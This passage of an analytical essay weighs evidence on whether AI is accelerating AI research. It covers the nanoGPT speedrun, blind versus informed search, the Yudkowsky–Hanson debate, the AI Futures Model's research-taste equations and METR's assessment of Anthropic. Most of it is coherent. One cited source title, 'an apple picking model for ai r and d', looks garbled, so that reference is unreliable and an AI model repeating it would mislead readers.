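By December 2025, the speedrun record was down to 2.1 minutes, about 15 times as fast as before Muon. Muon was an important invention, but its own factor was only 1.26, or about 9% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. It would take nearly 12 improvements of that size, multiplied together, to produce the whole speed-up. Muon's full contribution may be larger, because later improvements could depend on it.

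The record can't be used to estimate how much compute better algorithms have saved across the field, because it covers only one small model and one target. A change that helps there may not help a model a thousand times larger. Si and colleagues did not test their best recipes at larger scales either. This is a serious limitation for both people and agents, because in the search that produced Lion, many programs kept improving on small tasks while getting worse on large ones.

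AI systems have already beaten people at some parts of this work. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes TTT-Discover, an AI method that made a GPU routine used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, over 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task said that its strategy was similar to the best human ones, "but executed better". The gain came from carrying out known ideas well, as did most of the gains from Si and colleagues' search.

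### The missing blind baseline

None of these experiments measures how much better informed invention is than blind search, mainly because each test takes so much compute. Lion's search trained 20,000 to 30,000 programs. At 3.3 GPU-hours per test, running that many tests on the nanoGPT problem would take 67,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 22 to 33 times what Epoch gave each agent. Even that might not be enough, because a random edit can break a full training script in many more ways than it can break the short programs in Lion's search.

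Realistic tasks take even more compute. OpenRSI, a project that tests agents on developing large models, lists 18,432 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s for one run of its pre-training task. Ten runs of a blind control would take about 21 GPU-years.

The advantage of people over agents also hasn't been measured as a ratio of budgets. Epoch's agents never matched SDPO, and Si and colleagues' search never matched the speedrun record, so nobody knows whether more compute would be enough, or how much more they would need. Nor has anyone counted the failed human experiments behind SDPO or the speedrun record.

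A limited blind control would be feasible, however. Researchers could start from the nanoGPT problem's initial code and replace the language model's ideas with random changes to the settings and random swaps of standard components, keeping whatever lowers the loss. With the same 800 tests as the evolutionary search, this would take about 2,700 GPU-hours, less than Epoch gave a single agent. The control could not produce a mechanism like Muon or SDPO unless someone had already put the parts in the search space. But it would show how much of the 0.114 reduction in loss came from the language model's knowledge and how much from trying 800 things and keeping the best.

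## What the evidence implies for AI systems that improve AI

No laboratory has run a large blind search over modern training methods, but natural selection, which is also a blind search, produced the human brain. Yudkowsky used this history to argue that AI systems could improve AI designs very quickly. He reasoned that natural selection, though slow, produced human intelligence with no sign that further improvement was getting harder, and that engineers can reach the same results with less effort. An AI that is good at engineering should therefore, on his argument, improve minds far faster than evolution did.

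### The argument from natural selection

Population genetics can estimate how slow selection is. A new mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has about a 6% chance of spreading. If it does, it takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Mutations that depend on each other also have to spread in order, because if mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection can't favour B until A is common.

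Selection also can't aim for a design whose intermediate stages are useless. Freely rotating wheels are efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times because a partly formed wheel doesn't help an animal. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel and work towards it.

These facts don't give a general figure for the advantage of design. In the example with 40 yes-or-no choices, blind mutation needed only three and a half times as many tests as an orderly search, because every right choice raised the score. On short sorting programs, a blind search tested 2.6 million times as many candidates as AlphaDev and still failed. Natural selection probably faced both kinds of problem.

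The claim that improvement was not getting harder is based on the fossil record. Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. Brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising pace. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the one before, the later interval should have been much longer.

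Selection for intelligence may have become stronger, which would hide the rising difficulty of improving brains. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did, but argues that a mutation with a tiny benefit will rarely spread at all, so brain evolution would have nearly stopped if the benefits of new mutations had shrunk sharply. This is a reasonable argument about brains, but it doesn't show that returns to AI research won't diminish. The benefits that matter to evolution are reproductive, and a small gain in intelligence could have brought a large reproductive advantage if, for example, people competed to mate with whoever seemed smartest.

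Another objection is that we could only observe a planet where intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was. Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the easiest lock as on the hardest, so you can't tell from their times which was hard. By the same reasoning, very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread roughly evenly over Earth's history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to have plausibly included a hard step, and the 50 million years since our mouse-like ancestors are probably too short as well. Earlier steps could have been extremely unlikely.

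A problem can be very hard even if blind selection has solved it, though Yudkowsky also argues that a problem solved this way after 10^100 tries can't be, because selection is so unintelligent. In the Needle problem, for example, only one setting scores above zero. A lucky guess can find it, but no method that learns only from scores can do so reliably in reasonable time, so an engineer would need some other source of knowledge.

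The claim that engineers need less effort than selection has better support. Engineers can copy what evolution found and use tools that selection lacks, such as gradients. There are exceptions, as when directed methods barely beat random choice in architecture search, but in those cases people had already built their knowledge into the search space.

### From evolution to human researchers

Even if every step is right, the argument compares a designer with evolution, and human researchers are already designers. Yudkowsky himself describes sixty years of AI research as unthinkably fast on an evolutionary timescale. What matters for future progress is how much better an AI designer would be than the people now doing the work:

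AI's advantage over blind search = researchers' advantage over blind search × AI's advantage over researchers.

Suppose human researchers make progress a million times as fast as blind search, and an AI is twice as fast as they are. The AI is then two million times as fast as blind search, but replacing the researchers with it only doubles the rate of progress, because they already provide the factor of a million.

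There is much less evidence on the second factor. On eight unpublished tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempt. In Epoch AI's test, however, agents fell far short of one successful human invention.

Yudkowsky has separate reasons for expecting AI to outdo human researchers. People spend years in school, communicate slowly, duplicate each other's work and lose good ideas to bureaucracy. They also can't use what they discover to enlarge or speed up their own brains, while an AI could run on more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms. Most of these advantages would let AI do more research in a given time even if it were no better than people at choosing what to try.

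### Hanson's objection

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange that began in 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson disputed that a small team or a single AI could get far ahead by improving its own tools. The book discusses Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

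Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a project's output becomes its own input. A better computer mouse makes a programmer slightly faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas a better AI can replace the AI that designed it.

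The nanoGPT speedrun fits Hanson's description of progress, because even Muon accounted for only a small part of the total speed-up and a crowd of contributors found the rest. But small insights don't have to come from people. A company that can run many thousands of capable agents may be able to use them in place of that crowd, and the strength of Hanson's objection would then depend on how good the agents are.

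### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Forecasters have tried to turn this debate into equations. The best-developed example is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario. It treats research effort as a product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Research taste is how much progress researchers get from each experiment. Experiment throughput depends on computing power and on coding labour, because someone has to write and run the experiments. The model combines them by the formula

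X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

C and L are experiment compute and coding labour relative to their starting levels, adjusted for diminishing returns. The weight α sets how much compute matters, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The forecasters' middle estimate of ρ is −0.155. With that value and equal weights, unlimited coding labour would multiply throughput by about 87 on the same computers. With ρ = −1, throughput would only double. Small changes in ρ, which nobody has measured well, can therefore determine whether automated coding transforms research or is soon limited by compute.

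The model sets taste at 1 for the median researcher at an AI company and 3.7 for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile. It assumes a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI systems gain standard deviations as they improve, and they replace the researchers they surpass. The company's taste is the average over the remaining researchers, human or AI. An AI equal to the median researcher would raise that average by only 12%, while one at the 99.9th percentile would multiply it by 3.4.

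The evidence for this curve is slight. Answers to a survey of 12 people implied that each standard deviation near the top multiplies taste by about as much as one lower down. The median ratio between the two was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. This supports the shape of the curve within the human range, but the survey measured opinions, and the forecasters advise great caution about it. Researchers often disagree about which proposals are good, so their opinions about who has good taste may also be unreliable.

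The model also extends the curve beyond the human range. If the pattern continued, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste. The model includes an upper limit that slows this growth, but nobody has observed a researcher near that level.

The results are very sensitive to these assumptions. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The forecast date for its arrival originally depended on the length of the software tasks AI could complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what length would be enough, and added forecasts based on coding speed-ups and revenue.

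Progress after the automated coder depends most on how much taste AI gains as its training improves. In an earlier version of the model, using the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, 38% of simulations reached a point where better taste alone kept accelerating progress. The median simulation took five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence, but Lifland estimated two years after accounting for factors outside the model. Other plausible assumptions, such as a smaller gap between median and top researchers, could lengthen the interval to more than six and a half years.

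### When better taste makes growth accelerate

A much simpler model shows why the growth of taste matters more than its current level. Let progress be the number of experiments multiplied by the average gain per experiment. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments a year, with an average gain of one unit each. If better choices raise that gain by a factor of 1.6, as in Meta's experiment with a research agent, the company makes 160 units of progress a year instead of 100. It makes 160 the next year too, because a constant advantage raises the rate of progress only once.

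For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to improve the next round of research. Let A be the ability of the current AI, starting at 1. Taste rises in proportion to A^a, and the difficulty of finding further improvements rises in proportion to A^b. With a fixed number of experiments per year, the percentage growth rate of ability is

(1/A) dA/dt = r A^(a−b),

where r is the growth rate at the start. If a is larger than b, growth accelerates. If b is larger, growth slows even though the AI is getting better at research. The AI Futures Model has the same condition for acceleration through taste alone.

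Suppose ability takes 12 months to double the first time, and b is 0.5. If a is 0.7, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and if a is 0.3, each doubling divides the growth rate by that factor.

| Doubling of ability | a = 0.7 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
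| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that ability would become infinite in less than eight years. That can't happen, so either *a* would have to fall or ability would have to reach some physical limit first. A one-off advantage of 1.6 would divide every time in the table by 1.6. Ten doublings would then take 3.6 years in the accelerating case and 12.6 in the slow one, but each doubling in the slow case would still take longer than the last.

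Even below the threshold, improving taste reduces the number of extra experiments needed to keep progress steady. With a = 0.3, a company could keep ability doubling every year by running 15% more experiments each year, compared with 41% more if taste did not improve.

The value of *a* depends on the AI Futures Model's assumption about how far top researchers' taste exceeds the median. If they have 3.7 times the median taste, an AI that gains one standard deviation each time its ability doubles has *a* = 0.61. If they have only twice the median taste, *a* falls to 0.32. With *b* = 0.5, the AI's progress would accelerate in the first case and slow in the second.

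Most selection experiments measure the level of taste at one moment, so they don't show the value of a. They do suggest that a can't stay constant if taste means only choosing from a list. In Meta's research agent, even the oracle's choices raised the final score only modestly. Once selection is nearly perfect, further gains in taste have to come from better proposals.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

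The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

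The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times the previous pace (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

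METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this a guess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the most important reasoning about AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks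 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Better choices or more experiments

METR's estimate covers the whole research process, so it doesn't show whether AI helps Anthropic choose better experiments or run more of them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers a way to break the estimate down. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

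AI progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles to four units and larger training runs still contribute one, algorithms must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If algorithms had accounted for two-thirds of past progress, that factor would be 2.5. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

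Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If compute growth doesn't change, doubling progress takes four times as much effective labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with this, but self-reports may be too optimistic.

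"Labour" here covers writing code, fixing errors, analysing results and deciding what to try. Better decisions could account for much of the speed-up. If AI also raised the gain per experiment by a factor of 1.6, a threefold increase in algorithmic progress would need only 1.9 times the throughput, and therefore 3.5 times the labour instead of nine times. But Meta's factor of 1.6 is an improvement over random choice. Anthropic's researchers were presumably already choosing much better than that, so AI would have to improve on their judgment to produce the same gain.

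Faster coding could also explain the acceleration, even if taste did not improve. The AI Futures Model's developers gave a 90% interval of 2 to 201 for the factor by which unlimited coding labour would speed up research. Nearly all of that range is above the threefold increase in Cotra's calculation. AI can also make each experiment cheaper, as AlphaEvolve did by improving data-centre scheduling and matrix multiplication.

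There is a little evidence from practice. In response to a discussion by METR's Thomas Kwa of Anthropic's reported productivity gains, one commenter described testing product ideas faster and at lower cost, but finding that about the same share were good. This is one person's experience in product development, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic. A large laboratory could also use records of past experiments to choose better ideas, since such records made language models much better at ranking new proposals in Amazon's tests.

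### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project responded to METR's assessment within a week. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large a probability below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

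They used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's contribution per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
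| Employees' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most depend on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in either would move several dates at once. The earliest date comes from the few simulations that predicted such a large speed-up. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecasts moved later. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

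The forecasts don't provide separate evidence that AI has good research taste. In the median simulation that matched the speed-up, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. But that figure comes from the overall pace of progress and the model's assumptions about coding and compute. If coding contributes more than assumed, AI with worse taste could produce the same pace. This matters for the forecast because taste could keep improving after extra coding labour stops helping.

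The forecasters could still be right about the dates. METR's assessment surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the pace of progress really has doubled, and if AI's contribution grows with its ability, simple extrapolation implies very rapid change.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

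Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that such extrapolations measure the right thing. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But most tests of that possibility use tasks whose results are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the experiment in which expert reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents had written on unpublished research questions.

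A comparison of software tasks partly supports this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes on half its attempts. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the horizon is around 20 times as long as on METR's standard tasks, though the author had expected only four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, and that gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. So AI does far better on the most easily checked work, but the evidence that ordinary work is falling further behind is weaker.

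Anthropic sees no such divergence. *When AI builds itself* reports that everything the company can measure, including success on open-ended tasks, has followed the same upward curve. Outsiders have few ways to test this. Two rejected papers can't establish a trend, and METR's estimate of doubled progress applies only to well-specified tasks.

Research taste, the ability to choose good research directions, is one of the hardest parts of the work to check. An agent can confirm within minutes that its code runs faster, but it may take months to find out whether an abandoned idea would have worked. The agents in the rejected projects ran many experiments but gave up too early on reasonable ideas.

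If AI speeds up only the checkable part of research, the rest soon limits overall progress. If researchers used to spend half their time on open-ended decisions and AI did everything else instantly, they could finish the same kind of project at most twice as fast. A tenfold gain in labour, like the one Cotra estimates, is possible only if the part that AI doesn't speed up took no more than a tenth of their time. Researchers can partly get around this limit by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about a few, if they have the compute. Otherwise, a tenfold gain would mean that AI is already helping with much of the judgment that Kapoor and colleagues believe it lacks.
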